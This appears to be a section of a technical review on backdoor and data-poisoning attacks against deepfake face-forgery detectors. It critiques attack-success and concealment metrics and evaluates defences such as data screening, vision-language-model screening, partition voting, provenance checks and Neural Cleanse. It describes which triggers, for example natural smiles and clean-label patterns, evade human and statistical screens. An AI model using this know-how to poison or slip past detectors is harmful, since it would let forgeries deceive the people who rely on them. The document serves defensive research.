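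The strongest argument that a detector's behaviour is independent of intent is that wrong labels alone can create a backdoor. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) created backdoors by relabelling existing photographs, without editing any images. For example, labelling every table with a pencil on it a "chair" makes the pencil a trigger. If a careless annotator made the same mistakes as an attacker, the two datasets would be identical, and so would the detectors trained on them, apart from chance in training. Likewise, a developer who mistakes a website's smiling GAN portraits for photographs labels them "real", as Han and colleagues' attacker would.

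A backdoor usually means something a person plants deliberately, so a rule about smiles that a detector picks up by accident is a learned bias. A forger who discovers and exploits that rule is using an adversarial example, because nobody tampered with the training.

An attacker is likely to pick a rare attribute so that the backdoor does not show up in ordinary test results. An accidental skew can involve any attribute, common or rare, and it usually extends to the test set because developers tend to draw the training and test sets from the same collection. The shortcut may then raise the detector's test score, but the gain disappears on faces from other sources.

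Remedies for backdoors and accidental correlations overlap. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) treats both as a simple feature that occurs too often with one label, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that each field borrow the other's methods. Adding 5,000 correctly labelled smiling fakes to the 1% case in the table above would cut a smiling fake's probability of "real" from 0.85 to 0.20. It would also weaken a smile rule that the detector had learned by accident. But the developer has to know that the smile is the problem, and an attacker who sees the dataset being balanced for smiles can switch to another attribute.

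## How attack success and concealment are measured

Most studies of backdoored detectors report benign accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR). Liang and colleagues report BD-AUC instead of ASR. None of these figures alone shows how many more fakes pass because of the backdoor, which is what a detector's operator needs to know.

### Benign accuracy

Benign accuracy shows whether a developer who tests the detector on ordinary faces is likely to notice a problem, but it does not show whether the detector has a backdoor.

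Accuracy can also stay the same when the kind of mistake changes. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of fakes that the detector calls real, and $e$ the false-alarm rate, the share of real faces that it calls fake. With equal numbers of real and fake test images, accuracy is $1-(m+e)/2$. A detector with $m=4\%$ and $e=4\%$ is 96% accurate, and so is one with $m=8\%$ and $e=0\%$, even though the second misses twice as many fakes.

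Stable benign accuracy means little if the detector was already poor before poisoning. Yuan and colleagues trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on DFDC, where MobileNet was 47.90% accurate before their clean-label attack and 47.40% after it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. They count such results as evidence that poisoning preserves a detector's function.

Other detectors changed more, with accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rising or falling by up to 6 percentage points after the clean-label attack. When F3Net was trained on DFDC itself, the poisoned version was about 9 points more accurate than the clean one (84.20% against 75.25%). There is no obvious reason poisoning would improve a detector that much, so ordinary variation between training runs is the likelier cause. With only one figure per setting, readers cannot distinguish that variation from damage caused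 by the poison.

### Attack success rate without a baseline

Attack success rate (ASR) counts every triggered fake that passes as real, including those that would have passed without the trigger. A good detector misses few fakes on familiar data, so this inflates ASR only slightly there, but it inflates ASR a great deal on unfamiliar data.

Before any attack, a ResNet trained on FaceForensics++ was 59.05% accurate on Celeb-DF. Yuan and colleagues drew equal numbers of real and fake faces from each dataset, so if their test set was also balanced, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate added up to $2\times(100-59.05)$, or 81.9%. Cao and Gong's detectors classified almost all faces as real when the fakes were unfamiliar. If this ResNet did the same, it was already missing about 80% of the fakes, and the trigger could have added only about 20 percentage points to reach the reported ASR of 99.95%.

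By the same calculation, each poisoned detector's miss rate without the trigger is at most twice its benign error rate, and it reaches that limit only if the detector never flags a real face as fake. The table applies this limit to the clean-label attack on detectors trained on FaceForensics++ (all figures in per cent).

| Detector | Celeb-DF: benign accuracy | Celeb-DF: highest possible miss rate, no trigger | Celeb-DF: ASR | DFDC: benign accuracy | DFDC: highest possible miss rate, no trigger | DFDC: ASR |
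| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 65.10 | 69.8 | 99.95 | 61.43 | 77.1 | 94.50 |
| EfficientNet | 57.95 | 84.1 | 100 | 60.60 | 78.8 | 87.85 |
| MobileNet | 55.50 | 89.0 | 100 | 47.40 | 100 | 99.90 |
| DenseNet | 58.45 | 83.1 | 100 | 59.13 | 81.7 | 99.60 |
| F3Net | 56.45 | 87.1 | 100 | 57.20 | 85.6 | 98.95 |
| SRM | 55.80 | 88.4 | 99.95 | 51.95 | 96.1 | 92.65 |
| NPR | 57.30 | 85.4 | 100 | 52.62 | 94.8 | 96.10 |
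| FG | 56.47 | 87.1 | 100 | 53.52 | 93.0 | 92.50 |

On Celeb-DF, the trigger must have added at least 30 points for ResNet and at least 11 for every other detector. On DFDC, it may have added nothing for MobileNet, SRM and FG. These are the smallest effects consistent with the published figures, and the true effects could be much larger.

The evidence is much stronger where the detectors worked well. By the same calculation, the clean-label trigger added at least 86 points for all eight detectors on FaceForensics++. Yuan and colleagues also used the trigger generator from FaceForensics++ to poison Celeb-DF and DFDC, and trained new detectors on them. ASR was between 90.25% and 100%, and the trigger must have added at least 44 points in every case, so the attack also works with new training data. It remains unclear how well an already poisoned detector responds to triggered fakes from an unfamiliar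 dataset.

Their dirty-label test on Celeb-DF also gives 99.95% for ResNet, but that figure probably counts genuine faces rejected, not fakes that pass.

### Comparing miss rates with and without the trigger

A better measure is the increase in the miss rate when the attacker adds the trigger. For a detector that gives a fake $x$ the score $s(x)$, it is

$$\Delta=\Pr\big[s(\hat{x})\le\tau\big]-\Pr\big[s(x)\le\tau\big]$$

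where $\hat{x}$ is the same fake with the trigger. The tester sets the threshold $\tau$ so that the detector flags a fixed share of ordinary real faces, such as 1%. Without this condition, a detector that has simply become more lenient could look more vulnerable to the trigger.

One threshold may not suit every dataset. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors trained on several datasets that separate real from fake quite well within each one but judge single images poorly when the datasets are mixed. The datasets differ from each other more than real faces differ from fakes, so the fakes in one dataset may resemble the real faces in another. A tester should therefore set $\tau$ separately on real faces from each test set. Operators often don't know where an image comes from, so results at a single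 common threshold are also useful if the tester reports the false-alarm rate for each dataset.

Han and colleagues come closest to reporting $\Delta$, because they tested generated faces both with and without the trigger. With BadNets, the patch attack, 99.80% of the triggered faces passed and none of the others did, a difference of 99.8 points. With WaNet, 98.40% of the triggered faces and 1.90% of the others passed. They did not fix the false-alarm rate, but their detectors made so few errors on ordinary images that fixing it could hardly change the result.

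$\Delta$ still includes any effect that the trigger has without poisoning, so the tester should also measure that effect on a detector trained on clean data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes this control for general image classifiers. On clean models, the trigger produced the attacker's label about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, no more than chance for datasets with 10, 100 and 200 labels. For a forgery detector, the baseline is its own miss rate, which is not necessarily low and which the tester has to measure.

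### BD-AUC

According to *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection* (2026), the field came to rely on AUC because accuracy is sensitive to the threshold and to unequal numbers of real and fake images. BD-AUC, which Liang and colleagues adapted from AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold either. It measures how often an ordinary fake scores higher than a triggered one, with ties counting as half. This comparison gives it the baseline that ASR lacks, but it doesn't show whether any fake's label changes from "fake" to "real". The following cases are invented and use a threshold of 0.5.

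| Scores of ordinary fakes | Scores of triggered fakes | BD-AUC | Ordinary fakes that pass | Triggered fakes that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.9 | All 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 0.4 | All 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 0.9 | All 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All 0.9 | 40% at 0.1, the rest at 0.9 | 70% | 0% | 40% |

In the first case, BD-AUC is perfect, but no fake passes the detector. In the last, BD-AUC is only 70%, but two in five fakes pass, so a forger who can make many fakes would much prefer it.

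Liang and colleagues also give average scores for SBI on FaceForensics++, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fakes averaged 55.75 without their trigger and 15.97 with it. With a threshold of 50, at least 68% of the triggered fakes must have passed as real, or their average would be higher. But as many as 88% of the ordinary fakes could have passed too. An operator might also choose a threshold well below 50, because SBI's AUC of 92.06% means that most real faces scored lower than these fakes. So although the trigger lowers the average score by about 40 points, the share of fakes that it gets past the detector could be large or small.

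### One attack in three papers

BadNets illustrates how hard it is to compare results across papers. Its reported success ranges from nearly perfect to none.

| | Han and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | ASR 99.80% | ASR 65.72% on average | BD-AUC 48.12% to 62.30% |
| Poisoned images | Fakes labelled "real" | Real faces, true label | Real faces, true label |
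| Poisoning rate | 2.78% | 5% | 10% of videos |
| Fakes in the dataset | Wholly synthetic portraits | Swaps from one program | Four forging programs |
| Detectors | EfficientNet-B3 | ResNet, EfficientNet-B4, F3Net, SRM | Xception, SBI, Face X-ray |

Attacks that keep the true labels are normally weaker, which probably explains much of the gap. The poisoning rate can't explain why Yuan and colleagues' figure is lower, because they poisoned nearly twice as large a share of the data as Han and colleagues did.

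ASR also depends on the detector. Yuan and colleagues' average combines ASRs of 73.08% on ResNet, 83.89% on EfficientNet, 81.16% on F3Net and 24.75% on SRM. Without SRM, the average would be 79.38%. SRM detects high-frequency detail, and a plain patch has little except at its edges, which may be why the attack succeeded less often on SRM. On EfficientNet, the network most like Han and colleagues', the gap is 16 points.

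The patches may differ too. Han and colleagues used a white 20 × 20 pixel square in the bottom right corner. The other two papers don't give a size. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers in image classification, found that trigger size affects ASR more than the poisoning rate does, and that ASR varies drastically between models.

Liang and colleagues' figures are lower partly because BD-AUC is a different measure, on which a useless trigger scores 50%. If the patch worked completely on some fakes and not at all on the others, as in the last invented case, a BD-AUC of 62.30% on Xception would mean that it worked on about a quarter of them, which is almost the same as the patch's ASR on SRM. Scores near 48% on SBI and Face X-ray indicate that the patch failed, and the conflict between labels in detectors that make their own fakes is a good explanation. On Celeb-DF and DFD, Xception's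 BD-AUC for BadNets rose to 71.60% and 68.29%, while the other two detectors stayed close to 50%.

Results for the same attack can differ widely. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten backdoor attacks on four general image datasets. With the same network and 0.3% of the images poisoned, Narcissus, a clean-label attack, had an ASR of 98.97% on one dataset and 13.6% on another. BadNets, which they did not run as a clean-label attack, stayed between 86.7% and 100%. This is consistent with the view that true labels are a large part of why BadNets does poorly against forgery detectors, though none of the three papers tested it with both true and changed labels.

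### Image measures of concealment

The usual measure of a trigger's visibility is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change in pixel value, regardless of where in the image the changes occur. If every pixel becomes 4 brightness steps lighter, MSE is 16 and PSNR is 36.1 dB. If a patch covering 1% of the image becomes 40 steps lighter and the rest stays the same, PSNR is also 36.1 dB, but a viewer is far more likely to notice the patch than the slight overall change.

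Other measures have different limitations. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark, and a value of 1 means no difference. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images using features extracted by a neural network, and a lower value means the sets are more similar. Yuan and colleagues tested three attacks, including both versions of their own, and the measures gave conflicting results.

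| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISSBA | 30.48 | 0.9232 | 78.76 |
| Poisoned Forgery Face | 33.96 | 0.7807 | 6.86 |
| Passcode attack, dirty-label | 35.71 | 0.9572 | 11.78 |
| Passcode attack, clean-label | 29.89 | 0.9501 | 41.65 |

Poisoned Forgery Face is best by FID, second by PSNR and clearly worst by SSIM. SSIM is sensitive to fine regular patterns, such as the mesh grid that Yuan and colleagues saw in the Poisoned Forgery Face images. Their own clean-label trigger, the one with good evidence that fakes get past the detector, has the lowest PSNR of the four. They caution that these measures don't fully capture visual quality.

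PSNR figures from different papers are not interchangeable. Liang and colleagues report 35.13 dB for ISSBA, while Yuan and colleagues report 30.48 dB in their test, which means nearly three times as much squared change in the image.

### What people noticed

Liang and colleagues asked 74 people whether faces with triggers showed any sign of manipulation. Han and colleagues asked 22 people which images looked poisoned. The table also includes Liang and colleagues' image measures.

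| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | Largest pixel change | Flagged in the 74-person study | Flagged in the 22-person study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | not tested | 2.27% |
| BadNets | 26.62 | 221.88 | 64.86% | 61.36% |
| Blended | 31.66 | 12.41 | 81.98% | 100% |
| SIG | 19.35 | 40.00 | 88.28% | 77.27% |
| ISSBA | 35.13 | 56.48 | 50.45% | 88.64% |
| Label-consistent | 20.51 | 238.85 | 79.72% | not tested |
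| Poisoned Forgery Face | 35.19 | 10.84 | 37.38% | not tested |
| WaNet | – | – | not tested | 6.82% |
| Rough skin | – | – | not tested | 11.36% |
| Broad smile | – | – | not tested | 13.64% |
| Broad smile and young face | – | – | not tested | 9.09% |

People's judgments didn't always match the image measures. Blended has a better PSNR than BadNets and a far smaller maximum change, yet participants in both studies flagged it more often. Blended's faint cartoon over the whole face seems more noticeable than BadNets' bright square in the corner.

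The 74-person study has no false-alarm baseline, because every image was a deepfake with a trigger. A participant who noticed the forgery would have given the same answer as one who noticed the trigger. Poisoned Forgery Face is almost invisible if people would have flagged 35% of the same fakes without a trigger, but easy to see if they would have flagged only 5%. The comparison between triggers is more reliable, because Liang and colleagues describe applying all six to the fakes that each person saw. Their description implies 370 answers per trigger, five from each participant, but the percentages fit 222, or three each.

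Han and colleagues report a baseline, the 2.27% of clean images that participants flagged. Every percentage in their study is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that each person saw only two images per method. If so, participants flagged one clean image and between four and six images for each natural trigger. Even the gap between one and six would arise by chance about one time in nine if smiles were no more suspicious than clean images. The study shows that natural triggers are much harder to notice than patches or overlays, but it is too small to show that they are as inconspicuous as ordinary faces, or to rank them against one another or WaNet.

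Neither study tested people inspecting a training set, who see many images together and may notice a shared pattern even if it is too faint to attract attention in a single image. Tajalli and colleagues found that some attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time, so researchers should report which version their participants saw.

Concealment also depends on the traces a backdoor leaves inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of each backdoor in the images, in the features the network computes and in its weights, and found that no group of attacks left small traces in all three. WaNet, for instance, changes images very little but can leave clear traces inside the network. The researchers also warn that an attack may leave few traces simply because it failed to plant a working backdoor, so any claim of concealment should be reported with the attack's success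 rate.

### What a sound test would report

A sound test would train each detector once on clean data and once on poisoned data, then report the miss rates of both versions, with and without the trigger, at the same false-alarm rates. Testing with a decoy pattern of similar strength that never appeared in training would show whether the detector responds only to the trigger or to any disturbance. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar check with wrong passcodes, but they report those results only for FaceForensics++.

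The tester should repeat the training several times, with different random starting points and different choices of poisoned images, and report the spread. Tajalli and colleagues' results for one patch attack show the risk of relying on a single figure. The attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% with 0.3% of the images poisoned, but only 30.1% with 5% poisoned.

Papers should report the poisoning rate together with the number of images, videos and people the attacker altered, and the totals for the whole dataset and the affected class. The count should include images that the attacker altered for other reasons, such as the faces with wrong passcodes. An outsider may be able to contribute 50 photographs easily but not 5,000, even if each is 1% of its dataset.

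Training should also follow the detector's normal procedure. The supplement to *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2026) lists random changes to training images, including compression, noise, motion blur and the removal of small regions. Any of these could weaken a faint trigger pattern or cover a trigger patch before the network learns it.

The newest detectors in the three attack papers date from 2024. Better candidates for testing now include *DeepShield* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025), *DFD-HR* (2026) and Effort, which Cheng and colleagues use as a base for their own method. Effort and DFD-HR adapt a pretrained network by training a small set of added weights. *SoK* found that backdoors are easier to plant in networks trained from scratch, so these two may be harder to poison, but this would need to be tested directly.

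## Finding poisoned images before training and limiting their effect

A developer who receives a dataset of faces can try to find and delete the poisoned images before training the detector. Most automatic screens first train a throwaway network on the suspect data and let it learn any backdoor the data contains. They then look for images that differ from the rest of their class in the network's internal representation (the numbers that one of its layers computes), in their loss, or in how their loss changes during training.

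A screen's detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags.

### Looking for a second group within a class

Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, compare a network's representations of images with the same label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that the representations of images sharing a trigger become more similar to one another than to those of clean images in their class.

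Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller one as possibly poisoned. The usual algorithm, k-means, always returns two groups, even for a clean class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, therefore ignores the smaller group if it holds more than 35% of the class. In the attack by Yuan and colleagues, a defense with this cutoff could still catch the real faces with the correct passcode, which make up 10% of their class, but it would ignore the fakes with other passcodes, which make up half of their class.

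Spectral signatures scores each image by its distance from the class average along the direction $v$ in which the class varies most:

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the image's representation and $\bar h$ is the class average. The method flags the images with the highest scores as possibly poisoned. It works when the trigger causes the largest variation in the class, which is far from certain with faces. Suppose the variance is 1 in every direction before the trigger is added, and the trigger moves 10% of the class by 3 units. This adds $0.1\times0.9\times3^2=0.81$ to the variance in that direction. If half the class also comes from heavily compressed video, and compression moves those images by 2 units at right angles to the trigger, it adds $0.5\times0.5\times2^2=1$. The direction $v$ then lines up with the compression shift, and the scores don't depend on the trigger.

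The developer must also decide how many images to delete. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) removes the top 15% of each class. In a set of 20,000 faces with 1,000 poisoned images, this would delete 3,000 images, at least 2,000 of them clean. When several attackers poisoned the same dataset, spectral signatures did well on CIFAR-10 but failed on a set of road signs.

### Telltale and the course of the loss

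Some defences, including anti-backdoor learning, assume that the network learns poisoned images unusually quickly, so their loss is low early in training. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that this depends on the attack. When the attack used a white square and false labels, poisoned images had a lower loss than clean ones. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack, they had a higher loss throughout.

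Their screen, Telltale, therefore makes no assumption about which loss is higher. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the suspect data and record the loss on every image after each pass through the dataset. Keep only the part of the record after the network has stopped improving. In one test this was the last 28 of 120 passes.
2. Compress each image's record with a second network that is suited to sequences, to remove noise.
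3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the compressed record as a sum of waves with different strengths and starting points.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and does not need to know their number in advance. On clean data it should find only one.

A Fourier transform adds no information, so any benefit must come from how it arranges the points for clustering. Without this step, detection fell to 83.30% and false positives rose to 40.10%. Gao and colleagues don't mention readjusting the clustering distance for that test. If they didn't readjust it, that may explain part of the decline in performance.

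The table shows a selection of their results in per cent. The first six rows use CIFAR-10.

| Data and attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 1 | 99.90 | 0.17 |
| WaNet | 5 | 97.32 | 0.22 |
| ISSBA | 1 | 97.20 | 0.23 |
| Narcissus | 0.05 | 96.00 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.3 | 95.33 | 1.97 |
| No attack | 0 | – | 1.24 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 3 | 99.42 | 0.17 |
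| Age estimation from faces | 1 | 100 | 0.04 |

In the adaptive attack, some images carry part of the trigger but keep their true labels, which makes the poisoned images harder to separate from the clean ones inside the network. This attack had already defeated activation clustering and spectral signatures. In their abstract, Gao and colleagues give 0.61% as the highest false-positive rate across their evaluations, but the rate was higher for both the adaptive attack and the clean dataset.

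Even when the false-positive rate is low, most flagged images can be clean. The Narcissus test had 25 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000. A detection rate of 96% catches 24 of them, but a false-positive rate of 0.61% also flags about 305 clean images, so only about one flagged image in 14 is poisoned. Deleting every flagged image removes less than 1% of the dataset, but a flag is weak evidence against the person who contributed the image.

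### Semantic Counterfactual Residualization

Images of one class can differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and a screen may wrongly flag them as poisoned. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to subtract these differences before screening, using Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (*SCR*). The method needs a few trusted images of each class, 30 by default.

The developer trains a network on the suspect data and computes the representation $h_i$ of every image. SCR then looks for the mixture of trusted images from the same class that comes closest to it, and keeps what is left over:

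$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j^r,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge0,\qquad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

Here $h_j^r$ is the representation of a trusted image and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its share of the mixture. A large remainder $r_i$ is only weak evidence of poisoning, because the trusted images may contain nothing similar. SCR therefore checks whether many images in a class have remainders that point in the same direction. It models the remainders in each class as two groups, one centred on zero and the other on a common shift $u_c$.

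Next it decides which classes to search. It divides the length of $u_c$ by the square root of the number of features to get the shift strength $U_c$, and compares this with the other classes:

$$Z_c=\frac{U_c-\text{median}(U)}{\text{MAD}(U)}$$

MAD is the median distance of the classes from their median. SCR searches a class only if $Z_c$ exceeds 10. Within that class, it flags the images whose remainders extend along the shift past a threshold calibrated on the trusted images.

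Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On every dataset, SCR detected an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged an average of less than 2% of the clean ones. It flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the datasets. After the researchers deleted the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1%.

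The CIFAR-10 tests included BAAT, which resembles the smile attack because it uses attributes of the image content as its trigger. SCR found all of BAAT's poisoned images, while four of the eight other screening methods failed. One that failed was AGPD, from *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found no poisoned images in three of the four clean-label attacks. There is less evidence for SCR against clean-label attacks on the two larger datasets, because three of the four attacks did not work well enough there to be included.

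The false positives are also more harmful than the averages suggest. In the BAAT test, only the attacked class passed the threshold, so all the clean images that SCR flagged came from that class. They were 2.44% of the clean images in the dataset, but about 27% of those in the attacked class (about 1,200 of 4,500).

### Why forged faces are a harder case

The developers of Telltale and SCR did not test them on face-forgery data, and SCR in its published form cannot work on a detector with two labels. If the two classes have shift strengths $U_1$ and $U_2$, the median lies halfway between them, and both are $|U_1-U_2|/2$ away from it. The larger one then has

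$$Z=\frac{|U_1-U_2|/2}{|U_1-U_2|/2}=1$$

$Z$ never reaches 10, however strong the trigger, so SCR would keep every poisoned image. Dropping this comparison isn't a good fix, because it raised the average false-positive rate to between 47% and 63% in Yang and colleagues' tests. A developer could instead divide each label by source or generator and compare the resulting groups, but this would need testing.

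Telltale doesn't have this obstacle. It did well on film reviews with two labels and on photographs of faces, but the triggers in those tests were a misspelled word and a white square, both much cruder than a faint pattern or a smile.

The assumption that clean images of one class form a single group is also less reliable for forgery datasets. The differences that Cheng and colleagues described between face datasets can also occur within one dataset, since DFFD's real faces come from several sources. Any of these screens could flag a group of photographs from one camera as poisoned. For SCR, 30 trusted faces per class may be too few to represent every source, and images from a missing source would share a shift much as images with a trigger do.

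Deleting clean images by mistake could do particular harm. The network had misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged in the WaNet and ISSBA tests. In a face dataset, such images might come from dark or badly compressed videos, which a detector needs to see in training. But a forgery detector has only faint traces to tell real faces from fake ones, so a consistent trigger might stand out more clearly than it does among images of birds and cars.

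The loss is also harder to interpret for blending-artifact detectors, because the throwaway network would have to train on fakes generated from the photographs. Each photograph would yield a different fake on every pass, so the loss would fluctuate for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

A developer can test a screen for poisoned images by planting a known trigger in a copy of the dataset and counting how many of the altered images the screen finds. Running the same screen on trusted faces gives its false-positive rate.

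### Asking vision-language models to look

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, asked five commercial vision-language models whether photographs contained anything that might be a trigger, such as a patch, unnatural make-up or digital noise. They treated an image as poisoned if at least three models flagged it. They were protecting face recognition, not forgery detection, and used 100 images each from the PubFig and LFW face collections.

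| Model | Clean PubFig images flagged (of 90) | Poisoned PubFig images missed (of 10) | Clean LFW images flagged (of 83) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43 | 3 | 6 |
| o4-mini-high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Every model caught all 17 poisoned LFW images, and the majority vote caught all 27 poisoned faces. With so few images, though, the true detection rate could still be about 90%. GPT-4.1 alone did better than the vote. In all six of the vote's false alarms, Grok, Gemini and Claude outvoted the two OpenAI models. If those three had made their mistakes independently, all three would have wrongly flagged about two of the same clean PubFig images, not five.

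At the PubFig rate, a set of 19,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned faces would produce about 1,060 false alarms. Asking whether an image has been digitally modified also suits forgery detection poorly, because every fake has been. The question makes sense only for images labelled "real", where it might also catch mislabelled fakes. If the trigger is a natural-looking smile, the models have no visible sign of modification to detect.

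Wahida and colleagues keep the flagged images and alter their pixels until a classifier gives the correct label. They report that this succeeded every time. The same procedure produces adversarial examples, so the correct label does not prove that the trigger is gone. The classifier also has to be trained on clean data, although the researchers assume in their threat model that the defender has no verified clean dataset.

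### Letting many models vote

A developer who can't find the poisoned images can still limit each one's effect. In certified training by partition, the developer divides the dataset into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies every new image by a vote of the models. A poisoned image can influence only the model trained on the part that contains it.

Suppose that $m$ images are poisoned and each flips one vote. A flipped vote takes one from the winning side and gives one to the other, so it narrows the lead by two. The result is safe if

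$$n_{\text{fake}}-n_{\text{real}}>2m$$

where $n_{\text{fake}}$ and $n_{\text{real}}$ are the numbers of votes for each label. This holds for any trigger and requires no knowledge of the attack. It guarantees only that the poisoning did not change the verdict. If the trigger also fools models trained on clean data, as an adversarial example would, the verdict can still be wrong.

Each model, however, trains on very little data. If 1,000 of 20,000 images are poisoned, even a unanimous vote is safe only with more than 2,000 models, which leaves fewer than ten images for each. The next table shows how many poisoned images the vote can withstand when the same dataset is divided among fewer models.

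| Models | Images per model | Poisoned images withstood, unanimous vote | Poisoned images withstood, 80% of votes correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 200 | 49 | 29 |
| 500 | 40 | 249 | 149 |
| 2,001 | just under 10 | 1,000 | 600 |

At a poisoning rate $p$, each model must have fewer than $1/(2p)$ images. The limit is ten images at 5% and 1,000 at Narcissus's rate of 0.05%. Ten faces are far too few to train a forgery detector from scratch. A pretrained encoder would help, but all the models would share it, and the guarantee would not cover a backdoor in the encoder.

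Partitioning is more practical when the developer divides the data by contributor instead of by image. If five people supplied all 1,000 poisoned images, and each person's images stay together, the poison can flip at most five votes. Eleven models that would otherwise agree are then enough to keep the majority unchanged. But the developer has to know who the contributors are, because one attacker with hundreds of accounts counts as hundreds of people. For a detector such as Face X-ray, the software must also blend faces only within each part, or one poisoned photograph could end up in the training data of several models.

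Randomised smoothing provides another kind of certificate by training many models on noisy versions of the data. According to Wahida and colleagues, one such method, RAB, lowers accuracy by 6% to 16% even on simple datasets.

### Checking where the data came from

Provenance controls check who supplied a file and whether anyone has changed it since. They don't show whether the supplier's original was clean, so their value depends on who the attacker is.

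| Control | Attacker it stops | Attacker it does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File hash | Someone who alters the files on a mirror site or during download | The supplier, or anyone who can replace the published hash too |
| Signed release | Someone who takes over the download page but lacks the signing key | The supplier, or a contributor whose images the supplier accepted |
| Independent copy | Someone who altered one copy after the two separated | Anyone who poisoned the images before that |
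| Several suppliers | One dishonest supplier, if each supplier's data trains a separate model | Suppliers who work together, or a poisoned source that they share |
| Trusted set collected in-house | Any outside supplier or contributor, if the developer uses nothing else | A dishonest employee, or whoever made the downloaded network weights |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the supplier is the attacker, as in the passcode attack, the hash still matches because the poisoned file is the one the supplier meant to publish. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved the release, but it doesn't prove that the images are clean either.

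When images have an earlier public source, a developer can expose a dishonest supplier by comparing the supplied images with an independent copy. For example, DFFD reuses material from FaceForensics++, so a developer could align the matching frames and subtract one version from the other, which might reveal even a faint pattern. Resizing and recompression also create differences, so the developer would look for a pattern that recurs across many faces. This method doesn't work when the supplier filmed or generated the material itself, because there is no independent copy to compare.

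Using several suppliers does little good if the developer pools their data. Clean images from the other suppliers lower the poisoning rate, but they don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the detector to ignore it. Training a separate model on each supplier's data is more useful. If three such models all classify an image as fake, a single dishonest supplier cannot have changed the majority verdict, however many images it poisoned. This holds only if the suppliers didn't draw on the same material, which is a concern because so many datasets reuse FaceForensics++.

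In-house collection gives the strongest protection but costs the most. Even a small trusted set is useful, because SCR needs only 30 images per class and a developer can use the same faces to measure a screening method's false positives. Training only on trusted data is more realistic for a blending-artifact detector, because the developer has to collect only real faces. To detect wholly synthetic portraits, which have no blending seam, the developer would also have to generate fakes in-house or accept them from someone else.

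## Testing, repairing and shielding a trained detector

Screening the training images cannot help a developer who bought a finished detector or began to suspect the data only after training. That developer can still test the network for a backdoor, change its weights, or alter each image before the network scores it. Most of the evidence on how well these defences work for forgery detectors comes from the researchers who designed the attacks. They had more reason to perfect the attacks than the defences, and they ran the repair methods with settings from a general image benchmark.

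### Searching for a shortcut to one label

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a poisoned network, a small change should be enough to push any image into the attacker's label, while other labels should need larger changes. For each label $y$, the developer searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to a set of clean images $x$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

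The mask $m$ determines where the patch goes, $\Delta$ is the patch's content, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search is weighted towards small masks. If one label's mask is far smaller than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

Neural Cleanse tests whether a mask is "far smaller" by comparing its size with the median. Like SCR, this test fails on a forgery detector because there are only two labels, and neither can stand out from the median.

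Han and colleagues instead divided the size of the mask for "real" by the size of the mask for "fake". A low ratio suggests a backdoor that makes the detector answer "real". Their natural triggers had higher ratios than most pixel triggers, which made them harder to detect. WaNet, which warps images slightly, also had a high ratio. Han and colleagues attribute this to its "noise mode", which adds randomly warped training images with their true labels, much as the passcode attack adds faces with wrong passcodes.

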